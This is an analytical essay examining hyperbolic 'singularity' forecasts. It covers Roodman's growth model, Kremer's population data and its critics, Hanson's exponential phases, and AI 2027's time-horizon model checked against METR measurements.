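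### Roodman's random growth and the median of 2047

Roodman, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to allow for the accidents of history. A plague or a lucky invention changes the size of the economy, which changes how fast it grows afterwards, so a shock can shift the whole later course of growth. Roodman writes the idea informally as

growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shock

Here Y is gross world product, s scales the growth, δ allows for things that wear out or that people forget, and B determines how strongly growth depends on the size of Y. Roodman's preferred fit has B = 0.55. Since B = 1/k, the exponent k is about 1.8, which makes the curve a little less steep than a squared hyperbola.

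He fitted the model to output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and then simulated thousands of alternative histories. Of twenty that he plotted from the same starting point, one reached infinity by 3000 BCE and some had not reached it by 5000 CE. Half of the simulations that start from actual output in 2019 reach infinity by 2047.

Roodman gives a 95% range of ± 16 years around that date. This measures how precisely the data determine the median, so it is not a range in which 95% of the simulated explosions fall. It also takes the model and the choice of data for granted. His other fits show how much the choice of data matters:

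| Data used | Median singularity date |
|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, every tenth year after 1950 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every tenth year after 1950 | 2047 |

He mildly prefers the last row because people probably could not share ideas in the modern way before they had language, and annual figures mix short-term fluctuations with the long-run trend. These reasons are sensible, but using every year after 1950 instead of every tenth year moves the date by a quarter of a century.

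In the preferred fit, the chance that output never goes to infinity is about 1 in 10^69. It is this small because of the form of the equation: with B above zero, growth can accelerate or the economy can shrink away, but it cannot settle at a steady rate. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity possible rather than nearly certain, and he concluded that the model must leave something out. When he added natural resources that a growing economy depletes, a simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He therefore reads the infinity as a sign that long-run growth is unstable in both directions, and considers AI the most plausible cause of another acceleration.

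Roodman also backtested the model. For each date, he fitted it only to earlier data, simulated growth up to that date, and compared actual output with the simulations. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was higher than in over 90%, even though the data for the later two fits included the start of the industrial revolution. At all four dates since 1990, output was low relative to the simulations. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random, but they come in runs, so the model missed both the industrial acceleration and the later steadiness of growth.

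The percentiles understate the later miss. With the fitted constants, growth in 2019 should have been about 7% a year, but the average since 2010 was 3.5%. Under the model, a decade at half the expected rate is only mildly surprising, because the random part of annual growth at today's output is typically about 10 percentage points. But actual growth stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% in every year from 1951 to 2019, which would be very unlikely with shocks that large.

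Roodman's date has also moved. When he ended the same series in 2000, the median was 2031. Adding the next nineteen years of data made the median sixteen years later. De Long's output figures, also ended in 2000, gave 2022.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, suggests that the acceleration stopped because the demographic transition broke the feedback in which more output led to more people and so to more ideas. Davidson argues that this account can explain both ten thousand years of acceleration and about 150 years of steady growth in output per person in the richest countries.

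*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that in the most plausible theories, each new idea takes more effort than the last, so even steady growth requires an exponentially growing population. These theories do not predict any acceleration since 1880, but they allow growth to accelerate again if output again increases the number of people having ideas. They seem to explain the last century better than Roodman's equation, which treats the link between output and growth as permanent.

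### Growth rates in 2026

The next table gives average growth since 1950. Figures up to 2019 come from Roodman's series. The last row is approximate and uses International Monetary Fund growth rates for output. The last two columns give the output growth a curve needs to reach infinity in 2005 (with Korotayev and Malkov's exponent of 2) or in 2047 (with Roodman's exponent of 1.8).

| Period | Population | Output per person | Output | Required for 2005 | Required for 2047 |
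|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 1.9% | 2.7% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 1960–73 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| 1973–90 | 1.7% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 8.7% | 2.8% |
| 1990–2000 | 1.4% | 1.6% | 3.0% | 21% | 3.5% |
| 2000–10 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 3.8% | – | 4.3% |
| 2010–19 | 1.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% | – | 5.6% |
| 2019–25 | 0.9% | 2% | 3% | – | 7.3% |

In the 1990s, world output growth fell below the rate required for the 2047 date, at least two decades before Roodman published it. The shortfall was about half a percentage point until 2010, small enough to attribute to chance, but has since grown to over four points. Starting from actual output of $74 trillion in 2019, the curve would reach about $124 trillion in 2026, whereas actual output is roughly $90 trillion (all in 1990 dollars).

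As with population, each period's growth rate implies a singularity date. With Roodman's exponent, growth from 1960 to 1973 implies 2003, growth from 1973 to 1990 implies 2040, and growth in each of the next two decades implies about 2053. The date held steady over those two decades, the theory's best stretch since the 1960s, mostly because output per person grew faster as China and other poor countries caught up with richer ones. Growth in the 2010s implies 2066, and growth since 2019 implies the 2080s.

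For 2026 the fitted dates compare as follows:

| Fit | Singularity date | Growth required in 2026 | Current growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korotayev and Malkov, output | 2005 | date passed | 3% |
| Korotayev and Malkov, population | 2014 | date passed | 0.85% |
| Roodman, output per person | 2028 | 29% | 2% |
| Roodman, output | 2047 | 8.6% | 3% |
| Johansen and Sornette, population | 2052 | 5.2% | 0.85% |
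| Roodman, output with annual data | 2073 | 5.0% | 3% |
| Roodman, population | 2175 | 1.2% | 0.85% |

The dates in 2005 and 2014 have failed, and so has the 2022 date from De Long's figures. The 2028 date is about to fail too, though Roodman never took it seriously because his model fits output per person badly.

World output and population are growing too slowly to match the forecasts of 2047 and 2052. Output would have to grow almost three times as fast as it does now, and population about six times as fast. The oscillations in Johansen and Sornette's curve could lower the required population growth to about 3% a year, which is still more than three times the current rate. They gave no exponent for output, but even a simple hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2052 would require output growth of 3.8% a year, and the steeper curves that fit past data would require much faster growth.

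The dates of 2073 and 2175 are still possible, because a modest acceleration would put growth back on the curve. Output grew by 5% a year between 1960 and 1973. Population growth of 1.2% a year was normal until recently, but the growth rate is falling while the rate required by the curve slowly rises, so 2175 looks much less likely.

A large acceleration in output could still come despite these failed tests, but it would be a new development, and growth since 1990 shows no sign of it. The next clear checkpoint is 2043. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Roodman's model gives even odds that output will be growing by at least 30% a year by then.

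### Hanson's exponential phases

The economist Robin Hanson fitted much the same history without a singularity. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he treated world output over two million years as a combination of exponentials, one each for hunting, farming and industry, each growing at a constant rate. A faster-growing one is at first too small to noticeably affect the total, but it eventually overtakes the others and determines the growth rate of the whole economy. The growth rate therefore stays roughly constant for a long time, jumps, and becomes roughly constant again.

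Johansen and Sornette note that Hanson also plotted output against the time remaining until 2050 and found a reasonably straight line with bumps at the transitions. Past output can therefore look much the same whether it followed a hyperbola or a few successive exponentials, each steeper than the last. The two differ in the growth they imply for the present. Fifty years at 3% to 4% are evidence against a hyperbola, on which the growth rate should rise every decade, but a long steady stretch is normal between two of Hanson's jumps.

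Each phase of growth had been more than a hundred times faster than the one before, and Hanson suggested that another might begin within the next century, with a doubling time of days. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so growth a hundred times faster would double it in about ten weeks.

No such phase had begun by 2026, but the forecast remains open because most of a century is left. It was rightly very tentative, since three phases contain only two jumps, which are a poor guide to the size of a third and cannot show that there will be one. Roodman points out that the model can still reach infinity, because if the jumps kept coming by the same rule, each phase would be so much shorter than the last that the series would end in a singularity.

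### Dates from lists of milestones

Some researchers fit a curve to the dates of great events, such as the origin of life, the first tools and the industrial revolution, instead of to population or output. The physicist Alexander Panov compiled one such list, and in a 2018 re-analysis Korotayev obtained a singularity date of about 2027 from it and about 2029 from a similar list used by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Johansen and Sornette report that Nottale, Chaline and Grou found 2080 ± 30 from 14 economic crises since the Neolithic. In 1947, the French scholar François Meyer saw an acceleration in just four dates, 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750. The gaps between them shrink by a factor of about 2.5 each time, which would bring them to zero near 2190. The choice of list matters because nobody has a rule for what counts as a milestone. People know more about recent centuries and divide them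 more finely, so a list might include the computer and the internet separately but treat thousands of years of early farming as one event. If an author picks events so that each happened roughly a fixed number of times as long ago as the next, the gaps will shrink towards the author's own lifetime, and the fitted date will fall close to the present regardless of what happened in history. Agreement between two such lists is weak evidence, since their authors look back from about the same time and choose many of the same events. The forecasts are also almost impossible to score, because 2027 can pass without people agreeing on whether the next milestone has arrived.

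## How far the historical data could support any date

World population grew roughly along a hyperbola from about 1750 to 1970. Whether it did so earlier depends on population figures that are largely guesswork. Even in the better-recorded centuries, small changes to the data or the exponent move the singularity date by decades.

### Kremer's test

Kremer's basic model predicts that population grows at a rate proportional to its size. He tested this on population figures from one million BCE to 1990. The figures before 10,000 BCE were estimates by Deevey, the ecologist who in 1960 had expected a plateau. For 10,000 BCE to 1920, Kremer relied mainly on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), and for later dates he used UN figures. He calculated the average growth rate between each date and the next, then used regression to see how well population predicts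 that rate.

The population growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population. In Kremer's table, it was about half a percentage point a year for every billion people. Growth was 0.33% a year in 1700, when there were 0.61 billion people, 0.83% in 1900, with 1.6 billion, and 2.02% in 1960, with 3.0 billion. The ratio stays between 0.3 and 0.7 points per billion in every interval from 1650 to 1990. On a simple hyperbola this ratio is 1/K, so half a point per billion means a K of 200 billion, close to the 179 billion in the 1960 paper.

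Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years: Eurasia and Africa (as one region), the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The regions that started with more people later had better technology and faster population growth, as the model predicts. This is useful evidence for the feedback between people and ideas, because it doesn't depend on the world's recent acceleration. But there are very few cases, and the larger land masses also had more plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain the same ranking. The comparison also can't support a date, because many equations besides the hyperbola would produce that ranking.

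### Where the early figures come from

The most detailed criticism of Kremer's result is Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), a long review of the evidence on growth before the modern era. Garfinkel found very little support for the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the beginning of farming until the 20th century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

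Deevey's figures for still earlier times are no better. He later described his own treatment of the subject as "not very professional".

When curves fitted to several well-known data series agree about ancient growth, they do so partly because the series share a source, McEvedy and Jones's atlas. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for the book *What We Owe the Future*, reports that Maddison also drew heavily on the atlas for the centuries before 1500. Maddison's figures underlie most of Roodman's output series and Korotayev and Malkov's fits, and De Long's output series uses Kremer's population figures.

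More independent estimates differ a good deal. For the year 1, Kremer gives a world population of 170 million, while Johansen and Sornette used a UN figure of about 300 million. Estimates for the Middle Ages are usually within 10% of their average, though this may be partly because some were copied from others. Even for 1500 to 1800, Garfinkel calls the figures for most of the world "guesstimates". He recalls that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's then-current population differed by up to 15%.

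Errors of this size barely change the regression because the early centuries have very little influence on it. If the growth rate rises by half a percentage point for every billion people, the 170 million people Kremer estimates for the year 1 should have grown by 0.085% a year. His figures for the next thousand years give 0.04%. The predicted rate is about twice as high, but the gap of about 0.04 points is hard to see on a scale that runs up to 2%. A regression over a million years can therefore appear to fit very well even when nearly all the support for it comes from the last three centuries.

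### Did growth accelerate before 1700?

Everyone agrees that growth sped up during the last few centuries. Many economic historians think this was a one-off transition, which is the main rival view to Kremer's theory that growth should have been speeding up all along, including before the Industrial Revolution.

Garfinkel therefore repeated the regression with data only up to 1700. He used the rule

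growth rate = aN^b

where b = 1 gives the simple hyperbola and b = 0 gives exponential growth. His confidence interval for b ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. The data were thus compatible with no acceleration at all, and with a weak form of hyperbolic growth, but not with Kremer's b = 1. When he started in 10,000 BCE and added later data step by step, b did not become clearly positive until about 1750. The result was sensitive to method. If he gave longer intervals more weight, b was clearly above zero for most of the period, but mainly because of a single figure for growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE.

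In the discussion below the post, Roodman objected that b = 1 was the wrong target, because any b above zero eventually produces a singularity. His own estimate for world output was 0.55. Garfinkel accepted this criticism. It means a singularity is still possible, but it doesn't support the dates that came from simple hyperbolas, which all assume b = 1.

Roodman also thought Garfinkel was too hard on Kremer's regressions. Any curve fits any data if the differences between them can be called "noise", so a fair comparison needs an explicit model of the noise. Kremer had provided one and had checked whether his errors were independent, which almost nobody else in the field had done. This is a good defence of Kremer's statistics, but it doesn't make his data more reliable, and Roodman doubted that sophisticated mathematics was worth much with figures this bad.

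The AI researcher Paul Christiano offered a simpler argument for early acceleration. Suppose population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous ten thousand years. The estimates for 10,000 BCE are poor, but not poor enough to allow for that much growth, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period. Christiano pointed out that the argument depends on the figure for the year 0. If population only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is quite believable.

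The case for long-run acceleration before 1700 depends largely on whether world population in the year 1, which nobody counted, was nearer to 170 million or 300 million, the two published figures. In Kremer's figures, population grew 3.6-fold, from 170 million in the year 1 to 610 million in 1700. At that rate it would have grown about 1,800-fold over the previous ten thousand years, but it grew only about 40-fold, from 4 million to 170 million, so growth had clearly accelerated. If the population was 300 million in the year 1, it only doubled by 1700. The same rate would have produced a 65-fold increase over the previous ten thousand years, and growth from 4 million to 300 million is 75-fold. On those figures, average growth was no faster after the year 1 than before it.

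The rest of the disagreement is about how much to trust a simple equation. Christiano argued that a model with separate phases, such as Hanson's three exponentials, has more constants to choose, so any particular version of it is less likely to be right. Garfinkel gave more weight to the large differences between foraging, farming and industrial societies. Farmers could accumulate tools and draught animals in a way that foragers could not, and industrial societies have fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. He also argued that when a quantity's growth rate has recently jumped, a hyperbola will often be the simplest curve that fits, even if the jump was a one-off.

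He considered the two accounts at least comparably plausible, given how poor the data are, and did not claim to have shown that the jump was a one-off. Holden Karnofsky, who had used the long acceleration in his own argument about the coming century, leaned slightly toward the accelerating account in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. He still thought the data fitted that pattern reasonably well, but ambiguously. The two positions are close, and neither would justify forecasting a particular year.

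### A hyperbola only since about 1700

The 1960 paper presented its curve as a description of two thousand years. Yakovenko fitted world population from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that a curve with a singularity date of 2030 matched the data only from about 1693 to about 2000. Until about 3000 BCE, growth in his data was roughly exponential, with the population nearly tripling every 2,800 years. It then accelerated slowly until about 1700, along a curve with a singularity date of 3130. Around 1693, growth rose sharply, to about four times the earlier rate for a population of the same size.

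Kremer's figures show something similar. DeLong (1998) gives several of them in round numbers, and the table below adds those for 1900 and 1950. The last column shows the year when a simple hyperbola through the start and end of each period goes to infinity.

| Period | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Implied singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BCE | 4 to 50 | 0.03% | 220 BCE |
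| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 420 CE |
| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 2790 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 2330 |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% | 2110 |
| 1750–1850 | 720 to 1,200 | 0.51% | 2000 |
| 1850–1900 | 1,200 to 1,625 | 0.61% | 2041 |
| 1900–1950 | 1,625 to 2,516 | 0.87% | 2041 |

If one hyperbola fit the whole period, the implied date in the last column would stay the same, but it becomes stable only after 1750. Extrapolating from the figures up to the year 1 would have given an infinite population in the fifth century. Growth slowed instead, and the implied date moved more than two thousand years later.

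The 1960 curve also fits worse the further back one goes. It is 5% below Kremer's figure for 1750, 15% below for 1500 and 30% below for 1000. For the year 1 it gives little more than half of Kremer's figure and a third of the UN's. The "law" of 1960 therefore describes about three centuries, though the older data made the record look much longer.

Yakovenko's regimes deserve some caution because a series of curves will always fit better than one, and his early data have the same weaknesses as everyone else's. He attributes the turn around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, but Garfinkel notes that coal mattered little to the world economy until the 19th century. Garfinkel suggests that much of the earlier surge came from crops such as potatoes and maize, which spread from the Americas after 1500. If so, the rapid population growth came partly from an event that could happen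 only once, which makes it a poor basis for extrapolation.

### One past, several dates

Restricting the fit to recent centuries removes the worst data, but it doesn't settle the exponent. Johansen and Sornette list the years in which world population reached each billion: 1804, 1927, 1960, 1974, 1987 and 1999. Suppose a researcher assumes a singularity date and then finds the exponent that best fits these six points, by plotting the logarithm of population against the logarithm of the time remaining. Three assumed dates give the following:

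| Assumed date | Best exponent | Variation explained | Growth in 1974 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.94 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 23% |
| 2040 | 1.06 | 99.4% | 1.6% | 7.6% |
| 2050 | 1.18 | 99.3% | 1.5% | 4.9% |

The fits are almost equally good, and the curves separate only near the end, when the forecast matters most.

Johansen and Sornette describe the direct fit as "highly degenerate", meaning that many combinations of constants give almost the same error. Their free fit for population, which gave a date of 2078, had an exponent of 1.9, nearly twice the value in the 1960 paper.

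Korotayev and Malkov obtained a similar spread from a single set of population figures for the years 1 to 1973. A curve with an exponent of 1 gave a date of 2014 and explained 99.91% of the variation, while one with an exponent of 2 gave 2065 and explained 99.63%. The second curve scored this high even though it puts the world's population in the year 1 at only about 8 million. As with their output curve, the percentage of variation explained depends mostly on the most recent data, so it helps little in choosing between dates half a century apart.

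### Refitting the simple hyperbola

Fixing the exponent at 1 makes the date look much more certain. The backtest below fits a straight line to 1/N by least squares and finds the date when the line reaches zero. It uses Kremer's figures from 1800 to 1990, plus the UN's current estimates for 1975 and 2000. Kremer puts the population in 1800 at 0.9 billion, but the UN's date of 1804 for the first billion suggests it was nearly 1.0 billion, so the last column repeats the fits with the higher figure.

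| Years fitted | Date with 0.9 billion in 1800 | Date with 1.0 billion in 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1900 | 2026 | 2071 |
| 1800–1950 | 2037 | 2054 |
| 1800–1975 | 2030 | 2039 |
| 1950–2000 | 2030 | – |

The middle column is the best evidence for the hyperbola. A line through four 19th-century estimates points to the same year as the 1960 paper. It also gives 4.0 billion people for 1975, only 2% too low, and 5.6 billion for 1990, 6% too high. An exponential that continued the average 19th-century growth rate would give only 2.8 billion for 1990, about half the actual number.

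That success depends heavily on the first data point. With 1.0 billion people in 1800, the same method gives 3.3 billion for 1990, which is 38% too low, and moves the date 45 years later. Nobody in 1900 had Kremer's table or could have known which figure to use. The backtest is therefore much better evidence that growth was accelerating in the 19th century than it is for the 2026 date.

The published error bars are too narrow because they reflect only how far the data points lie from the fitted line. For the 1800–1900 fit, which uses four points, the usual formula gives the date a standard error of about 11 years. But an error in the figure for 1800 moves the line itself, and the points can still lie close to it. A plausible change in that figure shifts the date by four times the standard error.

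The fit to 1950–2000 is even more misleading. It gives 2030 with a standard error of only five years, although growth had stopped accelerating in the 1960s. The standard error formula assumes that the points scatter randomly around a straight line, but these points curve. Population is below the fitted curve in 1950, above it in 1970 and 1980, and 11% below it in 2000. The date implied by each decade's data alone moved from 2010 for the 1950s to about 2063 for the 1990s, and the fit averages these into a date near the middle.

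Refitting can hide a curve's failure, because a later date accommodates some of the slowdown. In *Hominid evolution* (2011), for example, Carter, a physicist at the Paris Observatory, fitted a simple hyperbola to UN figures up to about 2000 and obtained a date of 2040 with K = 240 billion. He preferred this to the earlier date of about 2025 because the later curve matched both recent decades and the Middle Ages better. He wrote that the uncertainties for ancient times were too large to distinguish between the two.

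Carter also wrote that a significant deviation from the hyperbola had "not yet become clearly observable". His revised curve fits the year 2000 well, giving 6.0 billion people against an actual 6.17 billion. But for 2010 it gives 8.0 billion people against an actual 7.0 billion, and annual growth of 3.3% against an actual rate of about 1.2%. The 1960 curve was already 60% too high by 2010. The deviation was easy to see in the growth rate before his paper appeared, and moving the date to 2040 had only narrowed the gap between the predicted and actual population. For 2026 his curve gives 17 billion people, about twice the actual population.

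Carter expected the hyperbolic phase to end soon, and he sketched a population that peaks around 2070 as one possibility. He also tried to derive K from biology by multiplying a human generation of about 20 years by the roughly ten billion bits of information in the genome. This gives 200 billion, which is close to the fitted values. But he intended it only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, which is too imprecise to support a date. For a given population N, the time left until the singularity is K/N, so doubling K doubles the wait. With the four billion people of 1975, a K of 200 billion puts the singularity in about 2025, and a K of 400 billion puts it in about 2075.

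## Accelerating curves fitted to AI progress

Forecasters who fit accelerating curves to AI have better measurements than anyone has for ancient populations, but those measurements cover only a few years. The practice is older than today's AI models. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* re-examined six trends that Koh and Magee had described in 2006 as roughly exponential. It used a family of curves that can grow faster or slower than an exponential, so the method did not assume acceleration. Doubling times were shrinking in all six trends.

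The best-known recent forecast of this kind concerns the time horizon of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates it by timing people on a set of mostly software tasks and then giving the same tasks to the models.

### The shrinking doubling time behind AI 2027

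In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, modelled the story's first step, the arrival of a "superhuman coder". A company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these systems as it has human research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

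The simpler of their two models extends METR's time horizon at 80% success until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. The horizon starts at 15 minutes in March 2025 and at first doubles every 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay the same, a 45% chance that it would shrink and a 10% chance that it would grow. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. If the doubling time shrinks, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

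The first doubling then takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.65. The total is a geometric series:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon therefore reaches infinity in December 2028, ten initial doubling times after the start. Lifland and Jurkovic called this option "superexponential" and gave no equation for it, but it is exactly hyperbolic. If H0 is the starting horizon, T0 the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each doubling shortens, then after a time t the horizon is

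H = H0/(1 − αt/T0)^k, where k = ln 2/(−ln(1 − α))

With α = 0.1, the doubling time is always a tenth of the time remaining until the singularity date. The exponent k is then 6.6, compared with about 1 for population and 1.8 for Roodman's output curve.

The starting horizon, H0, doesn't appear in the formula for that date, T0/α. A Reddit user demonstrated this by changing the starting horizon in the forecasters' code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. On the accelerating curve, the about 36 doublings from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes take 44 of the 45 months, and the horizon grows from 15 minutes to infinity in the last month.

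The required horizon also matters much less when doubling times shrink. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of about 250 working hours, and Lifland thought it needed ten working years, or 20,000 hours. From the same start, and before the model's other adjustments, the two curves reach these horizons as follows:

| 80% time horizon | Same doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
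|---|---|---|
| 250 hours | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 20,000 hours | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| Infinite | never | December 2028 |

An eighty-fold disagreement about the target shifts the forecast date by over two years on the exponential but only eight months on the hyperbola. The hyperbola's date depends far more on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. At 5%, the singularity date would be September 2032, and at 15% it would be September 2027. The April 2025 model used exactly 10% in every simulation, with no allowance for error.

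In the full model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027, and the single most likely year was 2026. His overall forecast had a later median, 2030, because it also drew on factors outside both models and on the second model, which added separate estimates for obstacles such as large codebases and vague instructions. Jurkovic's overall median was 2028. The year in the scenario's title was therefore earlier than either forecaster's overall median, but, as with the 1960 paper, the date was repeated more widely than the qualifications.

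### titotal's critique and the reply

The most detailed criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025), came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. Titotal accepts that a curve can be a useful approximation even if it eventually goes to infinity. But a forecaster who chooses such an unusual curve needs a reason for that shape, and titotal found the reasons weak.

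One reason was that METR's doubling time had been about 3.5 months since 2024, compared with seven months since 2019. But many curves fit a recent speed-up, including an exponential that has become steeper. Lifland and Jurkovic also suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one day to two days. titotal doubted that this holds for AI models, because they learn from examples, and examples of long projects are much scarcer than examples of short ones.

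The only argument for a curve that reaches infinity was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length should have an infinite horizon. The forecasters did not fully endorse this argument at the time. METR scores a model on how often it succeeds, not on whether it beats a person, and people also fail more often on longer tasks. The horizon stays finite as long as the model's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer.

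titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable constants, to METR's 11 data points to show how little the data constrained the shape. One was the forecasters' hyperbola, in which each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the one before. The other adds a squared-time term to ordinary exponential growth, so it accelerates forever without a singularity date. The fits were almost identical, but by 2030 the first curve gives an infinite time horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. The population data also left the shape of the curve ambiguous.

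The critique also found problems in the code. Running the model backwards implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. Much of the discrepancy came from a programming error in how the model increased the speed of research over time. Lifland and Jurkovic said that correcting it moved the median later by about nine months. A graph that the project had shared as its prediction did not come from the model, and Lifland agreed, after checking, that it was unrepresentative.

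In a reply under the critique, Lifland thanked titotal, offered a $500 reward for finding the mistakes, and said superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility. He also challenged critics to produce a better forecast. In a longer reply later in 2025, the forecasters said that corrections from titotal and another critic, and some of their own, had moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

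This is a large change for a forecast only months old, but the argument in the reply is fair. People have to make decisions that depend on when such systems arrive, and a flawed model that others can inspect and correct is more useful than an unexplained guess. The original precision is harder to defend, because the published 80% range for the time-horizon model, October 2025 to 2039, did not allow for errors in the code or for the choice of curve being wrong in ways the forecasters had not considered.

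In May 2025, the forecasters updated their model to let the shrinking begin at a longer horizon instead of only at the start. By titotal's count, about 90% of the simulated futures now accelerated eventually. In the longer reply, they said they should have given acceleration more than 45% from the beginning, and they now endorsed the argument from infinite horizons. But they narrowed the claim in the later version, where the horizon accelerates relative to "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. If effective compute grows more slowly, the horizon takes longer to reach any given length, so acceleration of this kind no longer implies a particular calendar date.

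The AI Futures Project's replacement model, *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), puts the median for full automation of coding roughly three to five years later than in April, mainly because it handles AI's contribution to AI research differently. In early 2026, the project also graded its scenario, *AI 2027*, and estimated that progress on the quantitative predictions for 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the superhuman coder would arrive in spring 2028, about three years after the scenario's publication, instead of in March 2027, 23 months after publication.

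### Measured horizons since the forecast

Readers can check the time-horizon curve against METR's figures, separately from the rest of the scenario. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon at 50% success of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. The next table starts both of the forecasters' curves from the 60-minute figure and gives all horizons in hours.

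| Date | Same doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| November 2025 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| February 2026 | 5.8 | 6.8 | about 12 |
| March 2026 | 7.4 | 9.4 | at least 16 |
| December 2026 | 27 | 68 | – |

The horizon grew faster than either curve. On the level test, *AI 2027*'s accelerating option was too low over its first year, at least before adding its allowance for AI-assisted research. The comparison is inexact because the forecast was for 80% success and the table uses 50%, and a model can improve greatly at tasks it sometimes completes without becoming as reliable on them.

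The growth-rate test is less favourable to the accelerating curve, which required a doubling time of 3.1 months by May 2026. That month the UK government's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. The gap casts only some doubt on the curve, because an estimated trend averages over earlier, slower growth and would overstate the current doubling time if doubling times were shrinking.

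METR's January figures give three doubling times for the 50% horizon, depending on where the calculation starts:

- 196 days since 2019
- 131 days since 2023
- 89 days since 2024

These doubling times could reflect steady acceleration or a single change of pace. The three periods overlap, and all include the rapid growth of 2024 and 2025. After a single change of pace, later starting dates would still give shorter doubling times, because each later start leaves out more of the slow years.

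The next comparison uses a hyperbola with the same exponent of 6.6 and a singularity date at the start of 2028, and an exponential that doubled every 367 days until the start of 2024 and every 89 days afterwards. The figures are average doubling times in days up to late 2025. They are calculated from the values at the start and end of each period, whereas METR fits a line through all the models.

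| Period | METR | Hyperbola | Exponential with one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 181 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 131 | 129 | 120 |
| Since 2024 | 89 | 113 | 89 |

The second curve matches METR exactly in two rows only because its two rates were calculated from those figures, so the comparison is a tie. The hyperbola comes closer for 2023 and misses somewhat for 2024, and a different exponent would improve the match. Three overlapping averages are too little data to tell the two shapes apart.

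Future measurements could distinguish the hyperbola from the exponential, but METR's current tests may not be able to. Starting from 5.3 hours in November 2025, the hyperbola gives 15 hours for March 2026 and the exponential gives 13. For December 2026 they give about 450 and 100 hours. At the start of 2028 the hyperbola is infinite, while the exponential is at about 2,100 hours, roughly one person's working year. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. The two curves are still within 20% of each other as they approach that limit.

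Even below 16 hours, the estimates depend on METR's method. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Taking 20% off the last point would lengthen the doubling time only from 89 days to about 93. But a 20% correction is as large as the gap between the hyperbola and the exponential in March 2026.

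Testing whether AI time horizons follow a hyperbola first requires longer tasks, and timing people on tasks that take weeks is slow and expensive.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score for each model and has not reached its limit. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. In a September 2026 update, Epoch reported a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year.

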